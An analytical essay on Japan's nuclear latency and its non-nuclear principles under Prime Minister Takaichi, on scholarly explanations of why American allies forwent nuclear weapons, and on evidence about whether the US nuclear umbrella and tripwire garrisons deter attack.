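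Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, calculates that Japan's plutonium stock would be enough for about 5,500 warheads. The arithmetic is right if each warhead takes 8 kilograms, the amount international inspectors treat as enough for one bomb. But Britain and France have held about four-fifths of the stock in recent years, and neither would ship it to a Japanese weapons programme. The plutonium in Japan would still be enough for around a thousand bombs. It is under international inspection, and because it comes from power reactors, it is harder, though not impossible, to use in a warhead.

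Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a nuclear weapon vary widely. Some commentators say six months, and in 2016 Joe Biden, then vice-president, recalled telling China's leader that Japan could do it "virtually overnight". A Japanese government paper leaked in 2006 estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen.

The gap comes mostly from different definitions of a weapon. A crude device that explodes in a test tunnel might take less than a year to build. A warhead small and reliable enough for a missile would take longer, and a force that could survive a Chinese first strike would probably take a decade or more. Inspectors would very likely notice a diversion of plutonium early, so Japan would spend much of that time without a finished deterrent and perhaps without American protection.

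Japan may have deliberately kept the option of building nuclear weapons. Global Times quotes an internal Foreign Ministry paper from 1969 that advised preserving "the economic and technological potential to produce nuclear weapons". But one planning paper is not enough to explain a nuclear industry that took half a century to build. Japan also had an energy motive, because it has almost no oil or gas and its governments had hoped that plutonium would fuel a new generation of reactors.

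### Takaichi and the third principle

Sanae Takaichi had criticised the third principle before she became prime minister in October 2025. In a 2024 book, she accepted the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons but thought it unrealistic to refuse entry to American weapons while expecting America to use them on Japan's behalf, according to Okaz's *Japan Faces a New Nuclear Dilemma*, a Saudi report based partly on The Japan Times. In 2022, as a minister in an earlier cabinet, she had asked for the National Security Strategy to drop its promise to "adhere" to the principles, Hung reports, but the promise stayed in.

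Her government is now rewriting that strategy and two related defence documents. In June the LDP's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the third principle. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) cites a report in the Mainichi Shimbun that the prime minister's office had asked the smaller party "to go a step further" than the LDP could. Xinhua is the Chinese state news agency and has reason to highlight such stories, but here it is repeating a Japanese newspaper.

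The practical reason for the review is a new American nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines. The Mainichi put its range at 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres and expected it to be deployed after 2032. Submarines carrying it might call at Yokosuka, so Japan would again face the question of whether to admit nuclear-armed vessels. That question had had little practical importance since 1991, when Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American ships and submarines.

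In October Takaichi told the Diet that Japan was still upholding the principles but that there was room to discuss how the new documents would describe them. She was answering Shinichi Isa, an opposition lawmaker, who insisted that neither a prime minister nor a cabinet could overturn the principles. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that by 10 November the government was considering a compromise that would keep all three principles but add an exception for emergencies, based on Okada's 2010 statement.

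Supporters can fairly say that putting the position in the strategy would change very little, and one senior official quoted by Hung preferred doing so to citing Okada indefinitely. But Okada was describing a painful decision about a ship's temporary visit. Depending on its wording, an exception allowing nuclear weapons "into Japan" could also cover storage on land. A future government might find it easier to invoke a written rule than to stake its survival on a new decision.

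Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior government official, wants Tokyo to go beyond the proposed compromise and revise the principle itself, and he thinks a visit by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China, according to The Japan Times' *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China* (2026). The visit would matter more as a signal than as added firepower, since a submarine could hit the same targets without entering port. It might persuade Beijing that Tokyo would not be frightened into closing its ports to the Americans in a crisis.

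Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, disagrees. In The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026), she argues that Japan can strengthen deterrence without changing its non-nuclear rule and should leave the issue out of the new documents. Hung cites a Foreign Ministry official who thinks the risks of changing the rule would outweigh the benefits once other countries react, and reports that many defence specialists in the governing LDP see almost no practical point in the change. Japan can already admit ships carrying nuclear weapons without knowing it if the US Navy will not say which ships carry them.

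Yoshiaki Yano, a retired general, rejects both camps' premise that the American umbrella is still credible. In an interview with Kubota (2026), *On the Premise That American Forces Will Not Come*, he argues that Japan should seriously consider its own submarine-based nuclear weapons. He opposes nuclear sharing because the American president would still decide whether to fire, and the bombs would make Japan a more tempting target. His objection to sharing is strong, but he is too quick to dismiss the umbrella. He points out that Washington sent no ground troops to Ukraine, but Ukraine never had an American guarantee.

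The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have campaigned against nuclear weapons for seventy years, and their main organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. They want Japan to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which would mean leaving the umbrella. In November 2025 the group protested outside the Diet with unions and political organisations over Takaichi's criticism of the non-nuclear policy. About 91,000 survivors were alive in March, with an average age of 86.6, according to official figures reported in Okaz. The survivors have had great moral authority in Japanese politics, and the taboo against nuclear weapons may weaken as they die.

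The government had not adopted the new strategy by early December, but the cabinet aims to approve the final text at the end of the month. A draft from late November kept the principles and added the emergency exception, according to Lam's *Japanese Government Plans Nuclear Submarines and an Exception to the Three Principles*, a Hong Kong summary of a Kyodo report. The draft also proposed studying nuclear-powered submarines, which would not need to carry nuclear weapons.

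On 4 December Okinawa's governor, Genta Koja, told the prefectural assembly that nuclear weapons must not enter Okinawa even in an emergency, as 72news.ru reported in *Okinawa's Governor Opposes Bringing In American Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Okinawa has about 70 per cent of the land that American forces use in Japan, and it is the only place for which a Japanese prime minister has signed an agreement to allow nuclear weapons in during an emergency.

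## Why did these allies not build their own bombs?

West Germany, Japan and Italy all looked into nuclear weapons while the United States was already protecting them. Of 27 states that relied on American protection during the Cold War, 12 explored or pursued a bomb, according to Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*. Many of them later gave up, and political scientists still disagree about why.

Germany, Japan and Italy may not have needed a bomb because the United States protected them, or American threats may have deterred them from building one. Voters and politicians at home may have ruled it out. The NPT and the trade in civilian nuclear technology may have made restraint more rewarding than a weapon. These explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different things.

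| Explanation | What it predicts | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| American protection | Allies lose interest when protection is strong and regain it when protection weakens | West Germany explored a bomb while hosting American troops and warheads |
| American threats | Allies stop when Washington threatens to withdraw protection or other help | Japan joined the NPT under fairly light American pressure |
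| Domestic opposition | Governments hold back even when their patron looks unreliable | Adenauer won an absolute majority while seeking nuclear-capable weapons |
| The NPT and civil nuclear trade | Allies stop when they join the treaty or need foreign fuel and technology | South Korea broke inspection rules after ratifying the treaty |

### Threatening an ally with abandonment

Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), studied West Germany from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that a patron may have to threaten to abandon an ally, as well as guarantee its security, to stop it from seeking a bomb. Miller explains that an ally in danger wants both a guarantee and a bomb because it can never be sure that its patron will still protect it in ten or twenty years. The patron therefore has to make the ally choose, by threatening to leave if it pursues a bomb and promising to stay if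 it gives up the effort. The threat should work best on an ally that depends heavily on its patron for defence, as West Germany did.

Much of the history fits this explanation. West Germany joined the secret project with France and Italy in 1957 despite the hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, and American officials threatened that the United States would leave Europe if West Germany sided with France. The Bundestag ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed West Germany's ties to NATO. Miller notes that West Germany showed interest in nuclear weapons again when Johnson later dropped the Multilateral Force. This suggests that the promises mattered as well as the threats.

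In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) raises the objection that if allies want a bomb because they fear abandonment, threatening to abandon them should make them want it more.

Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that a state builds a bomb only if it is both willing and able to. It is willing if the added security is worth more than the cost of the programme. It is able if its enemies would rather live with the bomb than start a war to prevent it.

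Suppose that a bomb would be worth 10 to an unprotected ally and would cost 3 to build. If the patron removes 60% of the danger, the bomb is still worth 4, so the ally is willing to build it. Suppose also that the enemy would lose 8 if the ally succeeded. By attacking first, the enemy would lose 50 if the patron fought back, but only 5 if the ally were alone. The enemy will therefore tolerate the bomb while the patron is there and attack if the patron leaves. When the patron threatens to leave, the ally wants a bomb more but also has reason to fear that it might not survive long enough to finish one.

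The example also shows that a guarantee makes a bomb less useful to the ally but safer to build. Debs and Monteiro expect threats to work only on allies that are weak compared with their enemies. A strong ally could finish the bomb alone, so the patron would have to offer it more protection instead.

*Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that Western Europe did not become an independent counterweight to Soviet power in large part because West Germany was weaker than the Soviet Union and exposed to a preventive Soviet attack. It gives less weight to a lack of resources or a wish to save money at American expense. If this is right, the Soviet threat explains some of the West German restraint that Gerzhoy attributes to the United States.

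Miller objects that Debs and Monteiro cannot explain why West Germany was interested in a bomb, since the United States shared West Germany's only serious enemy and had given it perhaps the strongest commitment in American history. They could reply that protection must also look reliable years ahead, and that Eisenhower hoped to bring American troops home. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to distinguish from Gerzhoy's.

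American threats do less to explain why West Germany finally signed the NPT. The conservative-led government had resisted American pressure to sign, but Brandt signed within weeks of taking office. The pressure had not changed much, so the timing probably owed more to the election. And if Krieger is right that West German leaders never sought their own arsenal, Washington had less to prevent than Gerzhoy supposes.

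### Britain and France

Britain and France both built bombs and stayed under American protection. Lanoszka thinks both were afraid that the United States would abandon them. Britain is a poor test of the umbrella because it started its programme in 1947, before NATO existed. But its programme does show that withholding technology may not be enough to stop an ally from building a bomb. Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946, although the two countries had worked together on the wartime bomb. Britain still tested its own in 1952.

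Debs and Monteiro expect an ally to want a bomb if it has important interests that its patron does not share. Britain and France had such interests overseas, and the United States openly opposed them at Suez in 1956. West Germany, Japan and Italy had lost their empires, and Washington largely shared their greatest fears. They had also lost the Second World War, and Badalassi and Gloriant trace the different nuclear paths of France and West Germany to the legacy of that war and the division of Europe. France, unlike West Germany, did not have to renounce nuclear weapons before it could have an army.

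### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States pressed him hard to stop between 1974 and 1976. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French purchase the following year.

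Lanoszka thinks this success is overrated, because the state of the programme made South Korea an easy target. The problem also returned in 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops. A South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could solve it by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this was nonsense, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Japan had no such weapons, but with American troops due to leave South Korea, the scientist evidently thought Japan was better protected. Carter eventually kept the troops in place, but South Korea continued to violate inspection rules into the early 1980s.

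Taiwan had more reason to worry, because the United States was improving relations with China and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. Debs and Monteiro cite Taiwan as a case where threatening to abandon an ally worked. The United States also insisted on intrusive inspections. But Taiwan resumed suspicious work after promising to stop. In 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected, the United States made Taiwan close a research reactor.

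In both countries, doubts about protection seem to have started the programme, and American pressure stopped it, though not at the first attempt. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to remove it later. He expects sudden troop withdrawals to be particularly dangerous, because allies judge a guarantee largely by the forces stationed in their country. He thinks that once an ally is interested, the patron's best leverage is the trade and technology the ally needs from it.

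### How much did Washington care?

Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been a main aim of American policy since 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up the world economy. Washington pursued nonproliferation through guarantees, treaties, sanctions and preventive attacks, and used these tools on friends as well as enemies. In Gavin's account, asking whether protection or coercion stopped West Germany from building a bomb is a little artificial, because both were part of the same effort.

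The United States opposed its allies' nuclear ambitions less consistently than Gavin's argument suggests. Eisenhower did not object to a West German bomb. Lanoszka adds that the Ford administration pressed Japan less than it could have, for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. He also suspects that Washington stopped South Korea partly to keep the peninsula stable while it sought better relations with China. Gavin's argument seems to fit the years after 1960 much better than the decade before.

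Miller thinks the United States had no reputation for punishing nuclear ambitions until the 1970s, which would explain why West Germany had not expected such harsh treatment. Lanoszka doubts that the campaigns against the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programs did much to build that reputation, because Washington conducted them quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan.

### The statistical evidence

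A simple count of the states that have considered nuclear weapons makes American guarantees look ineffective. According to Lanoszka, about thirty states have at least considered them since 1945. More than half of these were aligned with the United States, while only three had defence treaties with the Soviet Union. Five of fourteen NATO allies considered a bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

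In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) reached the more favourable conclusion that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. They combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s.

In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Reiter used statistical tests to compare different kinds of commitment. He found strong evidence that stationing foreign nuclear weapons in a country reduces its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. He attributes the weak result for alliances partly to allies' fear of entrapment (being drawn into each other's wars) as well as abandonment, which may lead a threatened state to refuse the commitments that would protect it best.

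Reiter's result on troops seems to contradict Lanoszka, who thinks allies care more about troops than about stationed nuclear weapons. But both could be right if a large garrison does little to reduce an ally's interest in a bomb, while the announcement that it is leaving increases that interest. South Korea's behaviour in the 1970s seems to fit this pattern closely. South Korea and West Germany are also difficult cases for Reiter, because both explored getting their own nuclear weapons while hosting American ones.

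All these studies face a selection problem, because a patron may choose to protect the states most tempted to build a bomb. Suppose 20 states have a dangerous neighbour and 20 do not. Without guarantees, 12 of the endangered states and two of the safe ones would seek a bomb. A patron then protects all the endangered states, and four of them change their minds. Eight of the 20 protected states would still seek a bomb, compared with two of the 20 unprotected ones. The guarantees would appear to quadruple the risk, although they had prevented four programmes.

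Researchers can try to compare only states in similar danger, but danger is hard to measure, and no state was just like West Germany except for lacking American protection. The bias can also make the guarantee look too effective. West Germany had to accept limits on nuclear weapons before it could join NATO, so its later restraint was not simply an effect of the guarantee.

A further difficulty, raised by Phillips in *Securing guarantees*, is that a nuclear programme can itself affect how firmly a patron commits to its ally. Even without a programme, Sato's talk of a Japanese bomb may have affected Johnson's commitment to Japan.

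The selection problem may be smaller for Reiter's finding on stationed weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser, cited by Debs and Monteiro, found little evidence that the United States placed its weapons abroad to stop the hosts from building their own. But if it placed the weapons with the most endangered allies for other reasons, Reiter's comparison could still understate their effect.

### Wanting a bomb because the promise is credible

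Healey's remark implies that an ally loses interest in a bomb once it is confident enough that its patron will retaliate. Lauren Sukin's surveys of South Koreans in 2018 and 2019 found something close to the opposite. In the 2019 survey, 58 per cent of respondents initially supported a South Korean bomb (Sukin 2021, in *Yongusil 103*). Support was 71 per cent among those told that the United States would very probably answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

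Sukin's explanation is that people feared unwanted nuclear use. A patron that is ready to use nuclear weapons may use them too soon or turn a small war into a nuclear one. *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020) argues that some people fear this more as the guarantee becomes more credible. Most respondents thought the United States would bring South Korea into an avoidable conflict, and some saw a South Korean bomb as a way to restrain the United States. The effect was also stronger among people who opposed using nuclear weapons.

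The earlier sum can include this fear. If p is the chance that the patron would retaliate, the ally's expected loss from abandonment was 20 × (1 − p). Suppose that the patron's readiness to fight also adds an expected loss of 30 × p from a war the ally does not want. The total is then 20 + 10p, which rises as the patron becomes more reliable. The total rises only if people fear entrapment more than abandonment. For this to be a reason to build a bomb, they must also believe that their own bomb would keep them out of an American war, which is far from certain.

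When Sukin told supporters of the bomb that sanctions would certainly follow, 72 per cent still wanted it. However, respondents face no consequences for a survey answer, and governments decide whether to build weapons. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* found that only 34 per cent of South Korean foreign policy thinkers believed their government should consider the nuclear option. It also concluded that support would rise dramatically if American commitments lost credibility, as the usual theory predicts.

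Another experiment, *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis*, found that American conventional and nuclear signals made South Koreans feel safer from North Korean attack. This is compatible with Sukin's result, because people can feel safer from North Korea and still worry about what the United States might do. But it is unclear whether her result applies to Germany, Japan and Italy. After Carte Blanche, many West Germans were also afraid of American nuclear weapons, but those who protested generally opposed German ones too.

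### Voters, treaties and reactor fuel

Domestic opposition to nuclear weapons is hard to separate from American protection, because a country can more easily refuse them when an ally has plenty. The opposition may partly depend on that protection. *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* (Kühn and Volpe, 2017) describes how Donald Trump's election in 2016 led some Germans to argue that they could no longer rely on Washington, and revived the idea of a European nuclear force. Dalton (2026) lists Germany and Japan among the friendly countries with at least some public debate about nuclear weapons. But public debate is still a long way from building a bomb, so the opposition may well survive some doubt about the United States.

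The political scientist Etel Solingen has a different domestic explanation. She argues that governments seeking growth through trade avoid nuclear weapons because a bomb would frighten neighbours and investors. This fits the post-war economies of West Germany, Japan and Italy rather well. Debs and Monteiro object that Solingen makes an exception for countries whose inward-looking neighbours seek nuclear weapons. Japan was in that position when China tested its bomb in 1964, so her theory makes no firm prediction about Japan, one of the cases it would otherwise explain best.

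Debs and Monteiro are also sceptical about the NPT. Six of today's nine nuclear-armed states already had the bomb when the treaty took effect in 1970, and Debs and Monteiro argue that the superpowers wanted the treaty largely to keep West Germany non-nuclear. Scheinman (2021) writes that the superpowers wanted to keep Japan non-nuclear too, and that China's nuclear test led the Johnson administration to favour a global treaty over sharing weapons within NATO. The NPT was therefore partly a legal means for the United States to put pressure on these allies.

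Debs and Monteiro argue that restrictions on nuclear trade will not stop a determined state, because a few nuclear weapons can do so much for its survival that it will accept almost any hardship to get them. This argument is persuasive for Pakistan, which had no dependable patron, but less so for a country that another state already protects. Such a country can live without a bomb and may give up on building one if doing so becomes harder.

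Some allies also gave up more than others when they agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Lanoszka notes that West Germany and Japan kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, while South Korea's agreements with the United States still forbid it to reprocess. West Germany and Japan could therefore forgo the bomb while keeping some of the technology they would need to build one.

### Weighing the explanations for each country

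American protection, and the fear of losing it, probably mattered most to West Germany. The country could not have defended itself against the Soviet Union while it built a bomb, so it had to listen to Washington. Gerzhoy is right that reassurance alone does not explain its behaviour, but there is little sign that threats alone would have worked, and Brandt's declaration on signing the NPT showed that he still expected NATO's protection.

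Japan's restraint seems to have depended on both American protection and domestic opposition. Sato could ask for the American nuclear promise only in private, and the academics who studied a Japanese bomb feared that it would divide the public and damage the alliance. American coercion explains less here, since Washington did not press Japan very hard. Domestic opposition made a bomb difficult even for leaders who favored the idea, and the umbrella let them avoid fighting the public over it.

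Italy is harder to judge because scholars have studied it less, and Debs and Monteiro cover it only in an appendix. Its governments wanted status more than protection from a particular enemy, so a bomb was never as valuable to them as it might have been to West Germany. Refusing to join the NPT would have lost it American goodwill and nuclear trade, so the penalties for refusing and the rewards for joining probably mattered more for Italy than for West Germany or Japan.

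## Does the umbrella prevent attacks?

Germany, Japan and Italy rely on an ally's nuclear weapons to deter attack. None has been invaded so far, but that record is weaker evidence for the umbrella than it seems. Suppose that without the umbrella each country would have faced a 0.3% chance of invasion every year. Each has been protected for roughly 75 years, or 225 years in all, so the chance that all three would have escaped invasion anyway is 0.997²²⁵, or about 51%. Even at a 1% annual risk, the chance would have been about 10%. These calculations treat the risks to the three countries as independent. In reality, a Soviet attack on West Germany would probably have spread to Italy, and linked risks make it even more likely that all three would have escaped invasion without the umbrella.

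Comparisons of protected and unprotected states have the same selection problem as the studies of weapons programmes. Here, the guarantees may also look more effective than they are if the United States gave them to states that enemies already expected it to defend.

### Threats made in a crisis

Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) covers 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened to attack another and a third state tried to prevent the attack with a threat of its own. Both threats had to be overt, so the paper leaves out Korea in 1950, where the United States had made no deterrent threat before the North attacked.

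In their data, deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened state, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Military alliances made no consistent difference to whether deterrence succeeded, nor did the defender's nuclear weapons, the overall strategic balance or the defender's firmness in earlier crises. After deterrence had failed, only an alliance and the military value of the state under attack were linked to the defender's willingness to fight.

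Taken at face value, this finding is evidence against the umbrella's effectiveness, since the umbrella consists of an alliance and nuclear weapons. But 54 cases is a small sample, and Huth and Russett acknowledged that leaving out Vietnam would markedly change one of their results. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988), Huth tested 58 cases and found that deterrence was more likely to succeed if the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory.

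Other researchers disputed the cases themselves. Huth and Russett judged that deterrent threats had succeeded in 34 of the 58. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history and accepted only ten cases as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, the two pairs agreed on what deterrence was but not on how to recognise an intention to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents or other evidence that the attacker had seriously intended to attack. Even famous cases are hard to classify. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a success, but Alexander George and Richard Smoke had counted it as a failure.

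Fearon thinks both pairs overlooked a deeper problem, which is that attackers choose which crises to start. He distinguishes between general deterrence, which stops a rival from making a challenge, and immediate deterrence, which stops it from attacking after it has made one. Suppose 100 rivals are tempted to attack an ally with a firm guarantee, and 100 others are tempted to attack an ally with only a vague promise.

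| | Firm guarantee | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who start a crisis | 10 | 50 |
| Rivals who back down when the patron threatens war | 5 | 42 |
| Rivals who attack | 5 | 8 |
| Success rate of threats made in a crisis | 50% | 84% |

The firm guarantee deters all but the ten most determined rivals, and half of those attack regardless of what the patron says. Under the vague promise, 50 rivals challenge the ally, but most are only probing and back down when they see that the patron is serious. The ally with the firm guarantee suffers fewer attacks, but a researcher who looked only at the crises would conclude that vague promises work better, because a smaller share of the crises under them end in an attack.

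This would explain why Lebow and Stein found so few successes. They kept only the cases with credible threats, where the attacker was probably determined enough to ignore them. It also means that Huth and Russett's finding on alliances is weak evidence about the umbrella, since a treaty deters mainly before any crisis begins.

Signorino and Tarar (2006) built both sides' choices into their statistical model and contradicted many of the earlier findings. They found that nuclear weapons and alliances influence what attackers and defenders decide, though many of the factors they studied help deterrence up to a point and then hurt it, or the reverse. If a different model can reverse the result on nuclear weapons, the data on crises are probably too limited to show whether the umbrella works.

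### Treaties and stationed weapons

A better test would also cover the years in which nobody started a crisis. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) used declassified documents and other sources to identify 23 cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a nuclear power stationed weapons abroad. They asked whether the hosts suffered fewer attacks than other countries.

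Fuhrmann and Sechser found a statistically negligible difference in attacks between countries that hosted an ally's nuclear weapons and countries that did not. But having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections they found, and far better than an ordinary alliance. They concluded that words, such as a nuclear ally's promise of defense, were "as good as deeds", such as stationing weapons on the protected country's soil.

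Fearon's idea of sinking costs does not easily explain this result, because stationing bombs abroad is far more expensive than signing a treaty. His other mechanism, tying hands, fits it better.

Defenders of stationed weapons could reply in several ways. The United States may have sent its weapons to the allies in most danger, which would hide any benefit. A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and governments kept some deployments secret. If a treaty with a nuclear power already prevents most attacks, there are few left for the weapons to prevent. These replies are reasons not to conclude that the weapons do nothing, but they aren't evidence that the weapons help.

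The idea of sunk costs may need revising. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that policymakers rarely explain their actions in terms of sunk costs, and that the theory is unclear about costs that continue into the future. A patron that has built a base must keep paying for it every year, and an enemy may learn more from those payments than from the original expense.

Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, are more favourable to stationing forces on an ally's territory. Using data since the Second World War, they found that general deterrence worked better for an American ally when a larger share of American military power was on its soil. It failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside the ally's territory. They reason that offshore forces can intervene anywhere, so enemies are less sure how the patron would use them.

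This does not really contradict Fuhrmann and Sechser, because an armoured brigade, unlike a stored nuclear bomb, can fight a conventional war. Japan has the combination that both studies support, with American troops in the country and the nuclear weapons elsewhere.

### How many troops?

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue that small garrisons add very little to deterrence. An attacker may doubt that killing a few hundred soldiers would bring a larger army. Or it may expect the larger army to come but hope to finish its conquest first, which specialists call a fait accompli. The patron would then have to accept the conquest or fight a long war to reverse it. On this view, a patron needs enough troops in place to change the local balance of power.

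Their best evidence comes from Korea, where Soviet records show what the attackers were thinking. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had assured him that it would be over in days. Stalin wanted it to be quick, telling Kim that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses."

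Korea is an imperfect test, because removing the troops also suggested that Washington cared less about the country. One of Stalin's reasons for refusing to back an invasion in 1949 was that the American troops would "interfere in case of hostilities", which is close to what Schelling would have predicted. Reiter and Poast reply that Stalin worried about American intervention both before and after the invasion began, so he had not decided that the Americans were indifferent and was relying on a quick victory. This is persuasive, but the United States had made no nuclear promise to South Korea. A quick victory is less attractive to an attacker who thinks the reply might be nuclear, because it would not protect the attacker's own cities.

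Reiter and Poast's argument about Belgium in 1914 is more speculative because nobody can test it. German planners were sure they could march through Belgium if they faced only the Belgian army, but they expected great difficulty if British troops were already there, and Britain had sent none. Reiter and Poast conclude that a large British force would have deterred Germany and that the First World War might well not have happened. They also admit that large forces do not always deter. North Vietnam fought on against a very large American army because it was willing to accept a long war.

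The tripwire theory also assumes that Americans would demand war if an enemy killed their soldiers. In *The tripwire effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) tested this on the American public with two kinds of survey experiment. A conjoint experiment randomly varies many features of a scenario to see which ones change people's answers. A vignette experiment varies only one or two details of a short story. Musgrave and Ward found that attacks on American troops increased support for intervention far less than analysts and policymakers commonly assume, if at all.

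*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), an article reposted by the blog Hot Air, describes an earlier survey that measured how having troops in the attacked country affects support for intervention. Troops raised support by about 3 percentage points, and a few thousand had as much effect as tens of thousands. An alliance treaty raised support by about 5 points.

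Reiter and Poast cite two surveys that give the theory more support. In one, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened an invader and then backed down if they had read that 20 Americans had died. In the other, British respondents reacted similarly to the deaths of four pilots. But real deaths have often not led to war. In 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 Americans, and Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Recruitment to the navy fell by 15 per cent. The United States also withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993.

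Some researchers still defend small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it hard for the patron to stay out, because nationalism makes the troops hard to abandon. Defenders can also cite Healey's five per cent, since a modest effect on public opinion might be enough to deter an enemy. That is possible, but a 3-point rise in support for intervention does not mean a president is 3 points more likely to order it. Presidents who would rather stay out can also calm the public.

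### Why there was no war over Berlin

West Berlin is the most famous apparent success of a small garrison, but there are other possible explanations for the long peace in Europe. NATO's conventional armies might have been strong enough to deter a Soviet invasion. The Soviet Union might never have wanted to invade. It might also have had little to gain economically, since Western Europe was worth far more as a prosperous trading region than as occupied ruins. The political scientist John Mueller argued in the 1980s that fear of another world war would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who is reasonably happy will avoid both.

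In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, renewed the demand in 1961, and that August approved closing the border between East and West Berlin. The crisis faded in 1962 with Western troops still in the city.

West Berlin's 12,000 Western troops were far too few to defend it, so the city should have fallen if local military strength had determined the outcome. NATO's armies in West Germany may have made a wider war look unattractive, but they could not have reached the city in time.

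If the Soviet Union did not want to invade, we would expect it to have pursued other goals and stopped once it had achieved enough of them. The archives fit this well. According to Reiter and Poast, East German and Soviet leaders discussed how to keep the East German economy going, stop people leaving, win Western recognition and perhaps close the routes into West Berlin. They did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. An invasion also made less economic sense than the Wall, because West Berlin would have added little to Soviet power, whereas the Wall kept East Germany's workers at home.

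Mueller's theory predicts that both sides would avoid a direct fight whatever weapons they had. The umbrella theory predicts much the same caution, but attributes it to fear of American retaliation. Either theory could explain why Khrushchev said privately in June 1959 that it was not worth pushing the West "to the wall", and why his allies spent the summer of 1961 debating how the West would react if they closed the border.

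Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison did not deter an attack, because no attack was planned. They are right that the 12,000 soldiers did not stop an imminent assault. But leaders who believe an attack would be suicidal have no reason to plan one, so the American commitment may explain why there was no plan. The documents cannot rule this out or show that the commitment was necessary.

Mueller's theory has more difficulty explaining 1939, when war broke out because one government was willing to risk it, even though most Europeans dreaded another great war. Nuclear weapons make it harder for such a government to misjudge the likely outcome. This is a good reason to think they helped prevent war in Europe, though it doesn't show how much they helped.

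The sea is a simpler possible explanation for why Japan was not invaded. Reiter and Poast judged in 2021 that Taiwan had the conventional forces to repel a Chinese landing, and Japan is larger and mostly further from China. So for much of the Cold War, Japan might have been fairly safe from invasion even without a nuclear promise, though not from missiles.

### Nuclear attack, invasion and pressure

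The evidence that the umbrella prevents nuclear attack is very weak, because nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Japan has avoided nuclear attack since then, but so has Brazil, which no patron protects. The case for the umbrella therefore depends almost entirely on the theory of deterrence, which is reasonable but untested.

There is moderately good evidence that the umbrella helps prevent conventional invasion. Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding that nuclear allies deter better than other allies is probably the best single result in its favour, and Gartzke and Kagotani's work on American forces suggests that the broader alliance deters attacks. It is harder to know how much of this deterrence comes from nuclear weapons, because the states that have them also tend to have the strongest conventional forces, and an enemy may fear those just as much.

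Within NATO, the umbrella may be least certain to prevent an attack on the Baltic states, since Russia could hope to seize them before reinforcements arrived. Reiter and Poast cite a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. NATO would then have had to choose between accepting the loss and starting a much larger war. Germany and Italy are less exposed because an attacker would have to cross other allies' territory first.

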